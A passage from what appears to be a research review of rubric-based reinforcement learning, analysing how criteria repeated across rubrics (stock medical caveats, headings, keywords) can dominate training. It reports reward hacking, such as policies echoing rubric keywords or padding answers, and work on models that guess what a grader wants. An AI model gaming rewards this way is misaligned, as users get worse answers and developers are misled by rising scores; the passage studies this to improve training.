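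Wang and colleagues then trained policies on the two kinds of rubrics. After 200 steps, the policy trained with retrieval scored 17.9 on HealthBench's hard cases, and the one trained without it scored 10.7. They present the loss of case-specific criteria as a likely reason for the gap. That may well contribute, but the retrieved rubrics and the test rubrics both came from HealthBench physicians. A policy trained on criteria modeled on HealthBench has an obvious advantage on HealthBench, regardless of how much those criteria repeat.

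Another of their experiments weakens that objection somewhat. They replaced the human-written examples with ones generated by four language models, then summarized and filtered. In a matched comparison at 140 steps, this version scored 15.6 and the version with human examples 15.3, so the examples apparently don't need to come from HealthBench's physicians. The machine-made examples cost more, at roughly $4,000 per thousand rubrics compared with $50 for reusing the human ones. Whether they also reduced repetition is unknown, because the duplicate counts cover only DeepSeek-R1 with human examples and DeepSeek-R1 without retrieval.

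The choice of model matters even with the same prompts. Wang and colleagues had five models write rubrics and trained a policy on each set. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B at a medium setting, gave the resulting policies scores from 10.0 for GPT-4.1's rubrics to 21.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5-Chat's rubrics led to a score of 11.0, and the researchers suggest that its criteria were too generic and didn't cover harmful mistakes well enough. The duplicate count didn't include GPT-5-Chat, so this explanation is their interpretation. The results do suggest that rubrics depend on the model's own tendencies as well as the instructions.

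### Three rubrics for the same task

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) found that even with such strong habits, a model's rubrics for the same software task vary considerably.

The aim is to grade a code change, or patch, without running it. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the project's code as it stood before the change and writes a rubric, typically with about ten criteria. GPT-5.4 then reads each patch and marks which criteria it meets. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with tests that show whether a patch works.

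For 100 of these tasks, the agent wrote three rubrics independently. The researchers scored 1,451 patches with all three, and the score of the same patch differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics, roughly the weight of one criterion in a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria. The ranking of the patches also changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.73 to 0.75 between rubrics. When the judge graded the same patches again with the same rubric, τ was 0.96. Most of the variation therefore came from the rubrics, and only a little from the judge.

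Some features stayed the same across rubrics because the system fixes them. Every criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 and belongs to one of four categories: which files change, whether the patch does what the task asks, whether it causes collateral damage, and how the code will behave when it runs. The agent decides how many criteria to put in each category.

The three sets of rubrics were also about equally good at separating working patches from broken ones, though the particular criteria changed from draft to draft. Gerek and colleagues measured how often a rubric scores a working patch above a broken one for the same task, where 0.5 would be chance. The averages for the three sets ranged from 0.818 to 0.842.

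This doesn't conflict with the repetition that Wang and colleagues found, because a model can vary its answers to one task and still repeat itself across many. Suppose a model puts each of two stock criteria into nine out of ten rubrics, whatever the task, and fills the rest of each rubric with eight criteria picked at random from 20 that suit the task. Two rubrics drafted for the same task will share only about three of their eight specific criteria, so scores will vary. Over 1,000 tasks, though, each stock criterion will appear about 900 times.

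The two studies also differ in subject and method, which limits the comparison. The coding agent reads a different body of code for each task, which probably helps it write specific criteria, just as retrieved cases help DeepSeek-R1. Even so, some of its criteria are generic. Those on collateral damage cover problems that could occur in almost any patch, such as weakened tests, mass renaming and unnecessary dependency changes. Used alone, they ranked working patches above broken ones only 58% of the time, compared with 76 or 77% for each of the other three categories. These criteria are reasonable, but a patch can meet all of them without fixing the bug.

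### What model-written rubrics miss

Comparisons with human rubrics show that model-written rubrics are also alike in what they leave out. *RubricBench* has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better and a human-written rubric. It tests how well language models pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with the human rubric.

DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better answer 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it wrote and 84.9% with one written by humans. The gap between its own rubric and the human one was about 27 points, and across the seven models compared, this gap ranged from 22 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 28 for GPT-5.1. The researchers selected hard pairs, with complicated requests, faulty reasoning and worse answers that look better because they are longer, neater or more confidently worded. The gap would probably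 be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Sampling more rubrics from the same model didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. With two human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. So a model's rubrics may vary a good deal, as Gerek and colleagues found, but never include the requirements that people consider most important.

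Models write unnecessary criteria more often than people do. The researchers rated 732 model-written and 574 human-written criteria on how necessary they were to the request and how strictly they were worded. They gave the lowest necessity rating to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the humans'. Models also wrote more criteria that were strict but unimportant, 13.7% compared with 8.4%. People tended to word important criteria more strictly, and this tendency was much weaker in models.

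One user asked for Java code that would convert SQL database queries to the format of another database, MongoDB, and handle every case. Handling every case isn't realistic, and the human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to define which cases it would cover. The model-written rubric treated the request as if that were possible, and required a specific software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. With that rubric, the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that was honest about its limits.

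A second user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that made up a 3% rate.

In both cases the model-written rubric took the user's premise as given and measured how well the answer carried it out. The safety questions suggest a wider pattern, though two examples can't show how common it is. OpenRubric, one of the automatic methods in the benchmark, reached 25% accuracy on these questions when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the rubrics. Accuracy was 91% with human rubrics that specified when to refuse. Counting duplicate criteria would not reveal this problem, because the problem is that many rubrics lack the same criterion. Such a gap could harm training at least as much as a stock phrase that appears everywhere.

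### Removing duplicates automatically

Developers can ask a model to remove overlapping criteria, but most such efforts work on one rubric at a time. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate systems, from the supplier Handshake.

Rubricon has one model write five drafts of a rubric and keeps the draft that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. For each criterion, it subtracts the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. A criterion that 80% of the strong model's answers and 60% of the weak model's answers meet gets a value of 0.2. It then adds useful criteria from the other four drafts, looks for requirements the rubric missed, and removes criteria that appear misleading or too easy to satisfy.

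Criteria from five independent drafts can easily overlap. To prevent this, Tkachenko and colleagues instruct the model to add only criteria that the current rubric doesn't cover. An older method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, filters out redundant criteria and gives less weight to criteria whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Either approach should help with a rubric like the one about the discolored foot, where an answer could earn points twice for the same list of warnings.

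Like Surge's tests of individual criteria, neither check compares rubrics across prompts, so neither would detect that every rubric required a numbered list. Rubricon's pass rates might even favor such a criterion. If the strong model tends to use numbered lists and the weak one doesn't, the criterion would appear to separate good answers from bad ones on every prompt, even if the lists had nothing to do with why the strong model's answers were better.

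## Keywords, formatting, coverage and caveats as recurring criteria

Besides numbered lists, rubrics often reward particular words, headings, coverage of expected points and advice to see a professional. Most of these are reasonable to want, but a policy can often supply them easily without improving the rest of the answer.

The table gives seven criteria from RubricHub, slightly shortened. The first five come from two rubrics that Yang and colleagues print in full, and the last two are samples from Mahmoud and colleagues. The right-hand columns are interpretations of the wording.

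| Feature | Criterion | Cheapest way to meet it | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | Uses the phrase "ligament laxity" to describe why young children are prone to an injury | Put the phrase in one sentence about young children | An explanation of the cause |
| Repeated terms | Uses each of two medical names for the injury at least twice | Repeat both names | Clear identification of the injury |
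| Titled section | Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" containing two set statements | Add the heading and two short sentences | Telling the reader when the injury becomes rare |
| Formula markup | Shows a calculation inside LaTeX delimiters, the marks that tell software to display a formula | Wrap the fractions in the marks | Readable mathematics |
| Numbered sections | Has at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings | Split the same text under four headings | A solution that is easy to follow |
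| Coverage | Lists at least three symptoms of a condition | List common symptoms without saying which ones matter | Enough detail to recognize the condition |
| Caveat | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action | End every answer with the same sentence | Getting patients to proper care |

### Keywords and formatting

The first three criteria in the table are for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. A good reply might take two sentences. Six of the rubric's 16 criteria are about wording or layout. Of the other three, one requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two specify how the ages must be arranged in the answer's sentences.

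Each of the six is a stricter version of a plainer criterion in the same rubric. For example, another criterion already gives credit for a short explanation linking the risk to ligament laxity, so an answer that explains this in the expected words earns credit twice. RubricHub's last step, in which a model adds harder criteria to a finished rubric, would tend to produce this kind of overlap.

A good answer can also fail the exact-phrase criterion. A parent may find "the ligament is still loose at that age" easier to understand than "ligament laxity", but only the second meets the criterion.

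The same rubric only weakly requires brevity. An answer must give the age range in a brief, direct statement, for example in the first sentence. A lenient judge might still pass an answer that opens with one short sentence giving the range and continues with several paragraphs on anatomy.

The criteria that require LaTeX and numbered sections come from a question about rolling a die. The user asks for the probability that the number is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2, and three correct lines of working without headings or markup would fail both criteria.

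A policy doesn't have access to the rubric while it writes, so it can't predict that one question's rubric requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". But it can learn habits that raise its average reward, such as using technical terms and dividing answers under headings. The exact title is specific to one prompt, while thousands of rubrics may reward titled sections.

Shan and Shao point out that keyword and format checks enforce only surface properties of a text. They also describe policies that repeat a rubric's keywords without doing the work, for instance by stating that they have ensured safety. They present their account of this reward hacking as a synthesis of earlier literature, not as an established finding.

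### Coverage

Coverage criteria vary a lot in how much they require. The weakest require only that an answer discuss a topic, such as the treatment options for a condition, and one sentence naming surgery and medication might be enough. A stronger one in the sample from Mahmoud and colleagues requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Any answer that meets this criterion contains a true and relevant fact. A policy could still meet such criteria by mentioning every fact it associates with the topic, but only if it states the required facts correctly.

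Small choices of wording can make a criterion much easier to meet. The grading instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues give their judges normally require an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion, but one item is enough when a list follows "such as", "for example" or "including". In their example, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets a criterion about ways to save electricity, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. Under these instructions, if a criterion reads "warns about complications, including" and then lists four, an answer needs to mention only one of them.

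Yes-or-no marking adds to the problem, because a passing mention and a careful explanation can earn the same credit. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a judge that instead grades coverage on a five-level scale, from superficial mention to near-ideal treatment. The judge is instructed not to treat a longer list as better coverage if the items are generic, repetitive or wrong.

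Another measurement suggests how much a rubric score depends on knowing what to include. Before any rubric training, Qwen2.5-7B earned a reference score of 0.25 on the medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used and 0.30 on the science questions. When the researchers put each question's rubric into the model's instructions, its scores rose to 0.75 and 0.65. Some of that increase must come from facts stated in the criteria, like the one about plasma volume, but the model could evidently produce most of what the rubrics required once it had seen them.

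### Caveats

Advice to consult a healthcare provider is probably the easiest of these features to add to every answer. One HealthBench criterion is "Advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation." A stock sentence at the end of an answer could satisfy both that criterion and the RubricHub one in the table, even if the rest of the answer recommended the wrong drug.

The RubricHub version is also poor advice in some situations if the policy follows it literally. Someone whose companion has collapsed and stopped breathing should call for help and start resuscitation, not wait to consult a provider first. The author presumably had non-emergencies in mind, but the wording doesn't limit the advice to them.

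### How much of the weight rewards presence

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what the judge has to check. They then applied the same categories to HealthBench. The figures are shares of the total weight.

| What the judge checks | RubricHub | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
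| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Meets a style or communication requirement | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Is correct, where the judge must verify the truth itself | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Avoids a stated fault | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
| Other | 1.1% | 1.4% |

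The first three rows concern facts and make up about 71% of the weight in RubricHub and 49% in HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues classify the correctness criteria as absence-based because an answer meets them by containing no errors.

In a RubricHub rubric with this average composition, presence-based criteria carry more than ten times the weight of absence-based ones. An answer can still lose points for getting a required fact wrong. But if it states everything the rubric asks for and adds five false claims on other matters, only the absence-based criteria, with about 8.6% of the weight, can penalize those claims.

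HealthBench is more balanced, at a little over three to one. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that its format accounts for part of the difference. HealthBench authors can give a fault negative points, and the classification counts the size of the penalty as weight. The RubricHub rubrics in this experiment have only positive weights, so an author who wants to forbid something has to phrase it as an achievement, for example "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

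The researchers report no human check of the labels, and some are debatable. One HealthBench criterion asks the answer to explain that a skin condition resembles others, and the classifier labeled it as a list of items. It labeled another, which asks for reasons to seek medical advice, as a specific statement, although that one could equally be a safety criterion. Errors like these would change individual rows but not the presence-based total.

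The style row is a bigger problem for the total because its RubricHub example asks for clear, jargon-free language, which a policy can't achieve by inserting something. Removing the whole style category would lower the presence-based share to 78.9% in RubricHub and 67.5% in HealthBench, still a large imbalance.

These percentages show how much weight each kind of criterion gets, but they don't measure how often criteria repeat across prompts. Nearly half of RubricHub's weight goes to specific statements, most of which probably suit only one or a few questions. Safety and style criteria are much easier to reuse. Together they carry 19.7% of the weight in RubricHub and 27.2% in HealthBench, so HealthBench's physician-written rubrics may put more weight on features that many prompts share, even though they reward presence less overall.

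### Why authors list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric author can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting an answer should contain, but not all the ways it might mislead, go off topic or sound too certain.

For the question about nursemaid's elbow, a physician could list the typical ages, the peak age and the age at which the injury becomes rare, and that would cover nearly everything a good answer needs. The possible faults are harder to list. A bad answer might give the wrong ages, confuse the injury with a fracture, invent a statistic, or put a page of anatomy before the age range, and an author who forbids all four would still miss others.

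A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" would cover every factual error, but the judge would have to check all the claims in the answer without being given facts to compare them against. An author who wants consistent grading therefore has a reason to write criteria that check whether specific content is present, even when errors matter more.

This applies to both people and language models. A model that works from a reference answer has another reason, because the reference shows what a good answer contains but little about how a bad one would fail.

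Shared guidance helps spread the same features across rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues recommend that a rubric cover accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety. Like RubricHub's design rules, this encourages criteria on style and safety for every prompt. But they also recommend negative criteria that name common or dangerous errors, and they say factual correctness must outweigh matters such as stylistic clarity.

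Scale also makes generic criteria more likely. Yang and colleagues say that specific, verifiable criteria would be ideal but are hard to maintain throughout a large dataset, so generic templates end up in it. This seems right for a dataset with millions of criteria, but it explains less about the nursemaid's elbow rubric, whose demands for an exact phrase and a section title are specific and easy to verify.

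### Rubrics that discourage caveats

A fixed rubric can also teach a policy to leave out caveats. One criterion in the nursemaid's elbow rubric requires the answer to focus on the age range and omit unrelated details of treatment or diagnosis. If an answer also tells parents to see a doctor when a child suddenly stops using an arm, a strict judge could call that advice unrelated and withhold the credit, even though a parent asking about this injury may well have a child in pain.

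The effect could be broader when the same rubric applies to many prompts. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentator's account, describes one such case in the training of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this account, Kimi K2 answered a wide range of prompts, and another instance of the model compared pairs of answers using predefined rubrics. The core rubric covered the main behaviors Moonshot wanted, including clarity and relevance.

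When a rubric rewards clarity, a judge choosing between two answers may find the one with fewer qualifications clearer. If so, the policy would learn to sound confident even when the evidence is uncertain. Testing this inference would require pairs of answers that differ only in whether they state their uncertainty.

Length limits might add to the pressure. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a token limit for each answer that varies by type of task. The training system cuts off and penalizes answers that exceed it. Moonshot said the aim was to stop answers from growing longer without enough benefit. But a policy that has to shorten its answers may well drop caveats that earn no credit.

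Some developers guard against judges that favor confidence. The judge instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* forbid credit for confident wording, headings or length in themselves. *MetaRubric* (2026) similarly bars its reference judges from rewarding "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty", which covers both empty comforting sentences and answers that omit a necessary caveat.

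### Telling useful features from easy ones

A feature's frequency in rubrics doesn't show whether it deserves its reward. Advice to seek emergency care may be common because many medical questions involve emergencies, while numbered headings may be common because authors can describe them briefly and judges can spot them immediately.

The user's request often determines whether a formatting criterion is appropriate. In an example from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the user asks for exactly three bullet points on photosynthesis, and the judge counts them. Counting is appropriate because a response with two or four bullets would not follow the request. The user with the die made no request about layout, so the criterion requiring four numbered sections needs some other justification.

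Caveats need a different check, since users rarely ask for them. One could separate medical questions about a possible danger from those about only a definition or historical fact, then compare how often criteria about seeing a doctor appear in each group. If they appear mainly in the first group, rubric authors are responding to the questions, but if the rates are similar, habit or a template is the likelier explanation.

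A more direct test would be to write two versions of an answer with the same content, one with the feature and one without, and ask experts who haven't seen the rubric which they prefer. If the feature doesn't affect their preference, it shouldn't earn much reward. The test would need to cover many kinds of question, because headings that clutter a two-line answer can help in a long report.

A criterion can also be too weak even when the feature it rewards is valuable. Patients benefit from knowing when to seek care, but if a criterion accepts any mention of a doctor, a policy earns no extra reward for telling them. To reward much the same help, the criterion could instead require the warning signs of the particular condition and what to do about each, which a stock sentence couldn't provide.

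## How a policy learns a shared criterion across all its tasks

A closing line that advises seeing a doctor can earn credit under thousands of rubrics, while the right dose of sodium bicarbonate earns credit under very few. This difference can push training toward the stock line, and simple arithmetic shows how strong the push could be. The argument is derived from how the reward works, not from measurements of what policies do.

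### A reward in two parts

Split the reward for an answer y to a prompt x into a shared part and a prompt-specific part:

R(x, y) = a S(y) + (1 − a) P(x, y)

S(y) is the score on the shared criteria, P(x, y) is the score on the prompt-specific ones, and a is the fraction of the rubric's weight that the shared criteria carry. S depends only on the answer y because the same text can meet the shared criteria on any prompt. This assumption holds almost exactly for "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" and less exactly for "uses clear language", since some subjects are harder to explain clearly.

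S reinforces features that earn credit regardless of the question, such as headings, an opening summary or a caveat, while P reinforces content that a particular question needs.

Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, and two of those criteria are the same in every rubric, so a = 0.2. If the policy goes from meeting the two shared criteria 40% of the time to always meeting them, the average reward rises by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The same improvement on one criterion specific to one prompt raises that prompt's reward by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the average over all 1,000 prompts by 0.00006. The first gain is 2,000 times as large, and the policy may achieve it by learning only one habit of form, such as opening every answer with a summary.

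This comparison slightly understates the value of the specific criteria, which still carry 80% of the weight. Raising the pass rate on all 8,000 of them from 40% to 100% would add 0.48, four times what the shared pair can add. The shared pair adds more per skill learned, but the size of that advantage depends on how many separate skills the specific criteria require. If better recall of medicine raised the pass rate on every specific criterion by 15 percentage points, that single skill would add 0.12, as much as the shared pair. But it is hard to improve medical knowledge broadly in a few hundred training steps, while almost any language model can already write a summary.

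The policy also gets far more practice on shared criteria. In two passes through the 1,000 prompts, it is graded on each specific criterion in two rollout groups and on each shared one in 2,000. Yang and colleagues note that a shared template is reinforced on every prompt at once, and their main training runs cover the data about 1.3 times, so two passes is a realistic number. *MetaRubric* encountered the same scarcity when adjusting weights according to the policy's errors. Errors on any single criterion were too sparse to guide the adjustments, so it pooled criteria that play similar roles.

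Difficult criteria have a further disadvantage, because GRPO can only reinforce behavior that appears in at least one answer in the group. If a policy meets a criterion 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain no success about 85% of the time. If it meets the criterion 40% of the time, almost every group will contain a success. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls criteria that no answer in the group meets *unexplored*. Criteria that require unusual facts seem more likely to be unexplored than criteria that require headings.

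### Why common lessons add up

The same idea appears in a theory of how neural networks learn in general. Training adjusts a network's parameters along a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the results fastest, and the overall gradient is the sum of the gradients from individual examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, gives a thought experiment with two examples, A and B. The network can improve on each in two equally good ways, and one of these ways helps both. The sum is then

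g = g_A + 2g_AB + g_B

The common direction g_AB is twice as strong as the others, so the network changes most in the way that helps both examples. If 1,000 examples have gradients of equal length, the total gradient is 1,000 times as long as a single one when they all point the same way, but only about 32 times as long (the square root of 1,000) when they point in unrelated directions. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) has a similar lemma for averages, in which a common component keeps its size as more examples are added, while independent components shrink.

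Chatterjee tested the theory on 60,000 images of handwritten digits by scrambling some of the labels. Correctly labeled images of a 7 have something in common, but the network has to memorize each scrambled label separately. It learned the correct labels faster, and memorized the scrambled ones too over about 170 passes through the data, far more than rubric training usually makes.

A small network that classifies digits differs greatly from a language model trained with reinforcement learning. The theory may also apply mainly to early training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that once a network gets the ordinary examples right, a few difficult ones strongly influence the gradient.

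Chatterjee proposed this to explain why networks generalize well. A pattern that many examples share is usually a real feature of the world, so learning it first helps a network generalize. In rubric training, the shared pattern may instead be a habit of the people or models that wrote the rubrics, but the gradients still add up in the same way.

A small training run in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) fits the prediction. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 320 instruction-following prompts with expert-written criteria. Criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, while some on content and facts remained unmet. The researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and call the breakdown exploratory. Users in such datasets often request a format, so the result may only show that form is easy to learn, whether or not many prompts share the same format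 criteria. Answers to the validation prompts also became a third shorter, so the policy wasn't simply adding material to raise its score.

### What happens once the habit is universal

A policy learns from a criterion only while some of its answers to the same prompt meet the criterion and others don't. If the policy meets the criterion with probability p, the variance of the verdict is p(1 − p). That is 0.24 when the policy meets it 40% of the time, 0.0475 at 95%, and zero at 100%. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly when the reward varies little among its likely answers, no matter how accurate the reward is.

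The fade may be less smooth than it looks from those numbers. When 95% of answers have the habit, all the answers in a group of 16 have it about 44% of the time, and the criterion then contributes nothing. But if only one answer lacks it and the group ties on everything else, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −3.87 and the others +0.26 each. The update therefore discourages the last few exceptions quite strongly.

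Once the policy has the habit of adding a summary, an answer that happens to leave it out scores lower than the rest of its group, so the update reinforces the habit. If the trainers delete the criterion, this reinforcement stops, but the habit can remain unless something penalizes it, such as a criterion against padding or a length limit. Many training objectives, including the one that Razin and colleagues analyze, also penalize the policy for drifting from the original model, which would work against a habit that no longer increased the reward.

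Training can also stop improving the quality of the feature, because yes-or-no verdicts hide differences between answers that all meet a criterion. *RuACT* took criteria that were already saturated at the start, meaning that all of a group's answers met them, and graded the answers on a finer scale. Of these criteria, 71% then showed differences between answers.

Some developers try to prevent saturation when they write the rubrics. The template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes an instruction to the rubric-writing model that most criteria "should not quickly become yes for all candidates." This could keep criteria that reward a universal habit out of new rubrics, but it wouldn't penalize the habit, so a policy that already had it could keep it.

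The two-part formula also oversimplifies training, because GRPO receives one total score for each answer. In an example from Xia and colleagues, four answers score 6, 4, 4 and 3 points. Only the two answers that score 4 meet a particular one-point criterion, but both are below the group's average of 4.25, so the update makes them less likely. When the researchers trained a model on the medical data from *Rubrics as Rewards*, over 25% of samples had at least one criterion suppressed in this way.

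A habit can therefore be penalized on a given prompt because the answers that have it also happen to get the dose wrong. Over 1,000 prompts, such accidents should mostly cancel out, leaving the habit's own effect on reward. But if the habit itself makes answers worse on other criteria, for instance because headings use up space that the content needed, the losses won't cancel out, and the specific criteria will reduce the reward for the habit.

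### When every author forgets the same fault

Shared authorship can also leave the same gap in many rubrics. For example, an author might have a 0.3 probability of forgetting to penalize a fault such as inventing a statistic. If five such authors each write one rubric independently, all five forget the penalty with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about one time in 400. If all five rubrics come from the same author or template, the probability is 0.3.

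Both arrangements produce an average of 3.5 penalties out of five, but independence makes it very unlikely that the fault goes unpenalized in all five cases.

However, one penalty in five may not be enough to stop a policy from inventing statistics. If an invented statistic gains 0.05 on every prompt and loses 0.10 wherever a rubric penalizes it, inventing statistics raises the average reward unless at least three of the five rubrics penalize it. With five independent authors, fewer than three rubrics do so 16% of the time, compared with 30% with a single author. Independence therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about two, instead of the factor of more than a hundred that would apply if one penalty were enough.

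Real authors fall between these extremes. Five physicians with the same training and guidelines may all overlook the same unusual error. Rubrics from one language model are probably closer to the single-author case, since sampling more of them brought no gain in *RubricBench*.

### When a shared criterion does harm

Most shared criteria are harmless or useful. For one to make answers worse, three conditions have to hold together:

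- The policy can produce the rewarded feature without the content it stands for.
- The judge accepts the feature on its own.
- Nothing in the reward charges for it.

A criterion that accepts any advice to see a doctor easily meets the first condition, but one that requires a dose of about 150 mEq does not, because the policy has to give the right number.

The *MetaRubric* researchers tested how often judges accept answers without the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever each answer needed to meet a chosen criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The content made some difference, then, but most of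 the credit survived without it. (If GPT-5.5 missed some of what it was supposed to delete, the first two figures are too high.)

In one example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The policy's response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and never gives a schedule, but it still gets credit for meeting that requirement.

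Penalizing an empty feature is difficult when the reward only adds up criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss the main point and make up the lost credit with material nobody requested. Its example is a policy that answers the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and fails both of the criteria that physicians wrote for the case. A worried parent has to spend time reading a reply that long, but a weighted sum of met criteria doesn't account for that time.

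A criterion can meet all three conditions without shared authorship. Even if it appears in only one rubric, it can spoil the answers to that rubric's prompt. When other rubrics share the criterion, the exploit earns reward on more prompts, so the policy is more likely to learn it and apply it to those prompts too.

### Could the habit be a good one?

Developers often want this kind of spread. If a policy learns from 1,000 rubrics to send people with dangerous symptoms to emergency care, it should do so on the next case as well. The same arithmetic applies to good habits and bad ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) relies on this idea. A language model compares pairs of answers using a fixed set of written principles, and its choices train the model that supplies the reward. The principles apply to every prompt because they are meant to teach general conduct.

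Even so, models trained too long on fixed principles answered most prompts designed to provoke harmful responses with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and some became too harsh. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which the earlier ones had not done. Behavior seemed to improve, though they judged this only informally.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes something similar with a single principle, to do what is good for humanity. One model performed best around step 250 of training, then showed signs of over-training. In the printed examples, which concern a choice between immortality and limitless power, one response picks immortality and gives reasons, while another recommends talking to family, friends and "qualified professionals such as doctors, lawyers, and counselors."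 The researchers mainly attribute the problem to the lack of helpfulness data in the reward model's training. If they're right, the problem came more from a reward that gave too little credit for answering the question than from using the same principle for every prompt.

The objection holds for criteria where the easiest way to earn credit also helps the reader. For example, a stock sentence about calling an ambulance could save a life. Comforting words for someone in distress are a harder case, because they help when they fit the situation but can seem dismissive when every answer includes them.

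### A fixed habit or a guess about the grader

A policy that earns credit for a shared criterion on every task may have learned a habit of always writing in a certain form, or it may have learned to work out what a grader is likely to want and supply that. Both raise the training reward, but they would lead to different behavior on unfamiliar tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example of a fixed habit. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

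ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favor answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. It also reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses outside that personality.

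The goblins illustrate well how a verbal habit that earns reward on many tasks also appears where nobody rewarded it. They are weaker evidence about rubrics, because the published account doesn't tie the reward to shared criteria. OpenAI also warns that later training can spread such a habit, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training data.

Guessing at the grader is harder to detect. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers separate the two by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that make it believe the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measure whose preference the model follows.

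The same approach could distinguish a policy that is guessing from one that is following a habit. Suppose a user wants a one-sentence text message telling a colleague that a meeting has moved, and the policy was trained on rubrics that reward headings. The table shows what each kind of policy should write.

| What the policy believes about the grader | Fixed habit of form | Guessing at the grader | Serving the user |
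|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Headings | Whatever it expects a grader of such messages to want | One sentence |
| The grader penalizes headings | Headings | One sentence | One sentence |
| The grader rewards headings | Headings | Headings | One sentence |

The test needs to compare the policy's answers when it believes the grader likes headings with its answers when it believes the grader dislikes them. Only a policy that guesses what the grader wants will change its answer between the two. If the test used only one belief, a guessing policy could look like one that uses headings out of habit (when it believes the grader likes them) or like a helpful one (when it believes the grader dislikes them).

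*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* proposes that reinforcement learning in general pushes models toward guessing what the grader rewards, because doing so earns a high reward under almost any reward function. Very similar rubrics might weaken this effect. If every rubric rewards headings, a policy gains nothing by working out who wrote the rubric for a given task, since always using headings earns that reward in full. Guessing helps when graders differ and the prompt contains clues about which one will grade the answer.

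If so, a training set with many different authors could weaken a policy's fixed habits while increasing the reward for guessing who wrote each rubric. A trainer could limit this by making sure the style or subject of a prompt doesn't reveal its rubric's author. Otherwise, using many authors might do more harm than good, because a habit is easy to notice when it appears in every answer, while a policy that guesses could drop its headings whenever a task looked like a test for them.

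## Training runs in which rubric scores rose and answers got worse

In several published training runs, rubric scores rose while answer quality stalled or fell. Shared authorship is mainly a concern about the rubrics, so it helps to check whether a poor judge alone could explain each result.

### Weak and strong judges on the same rubrics

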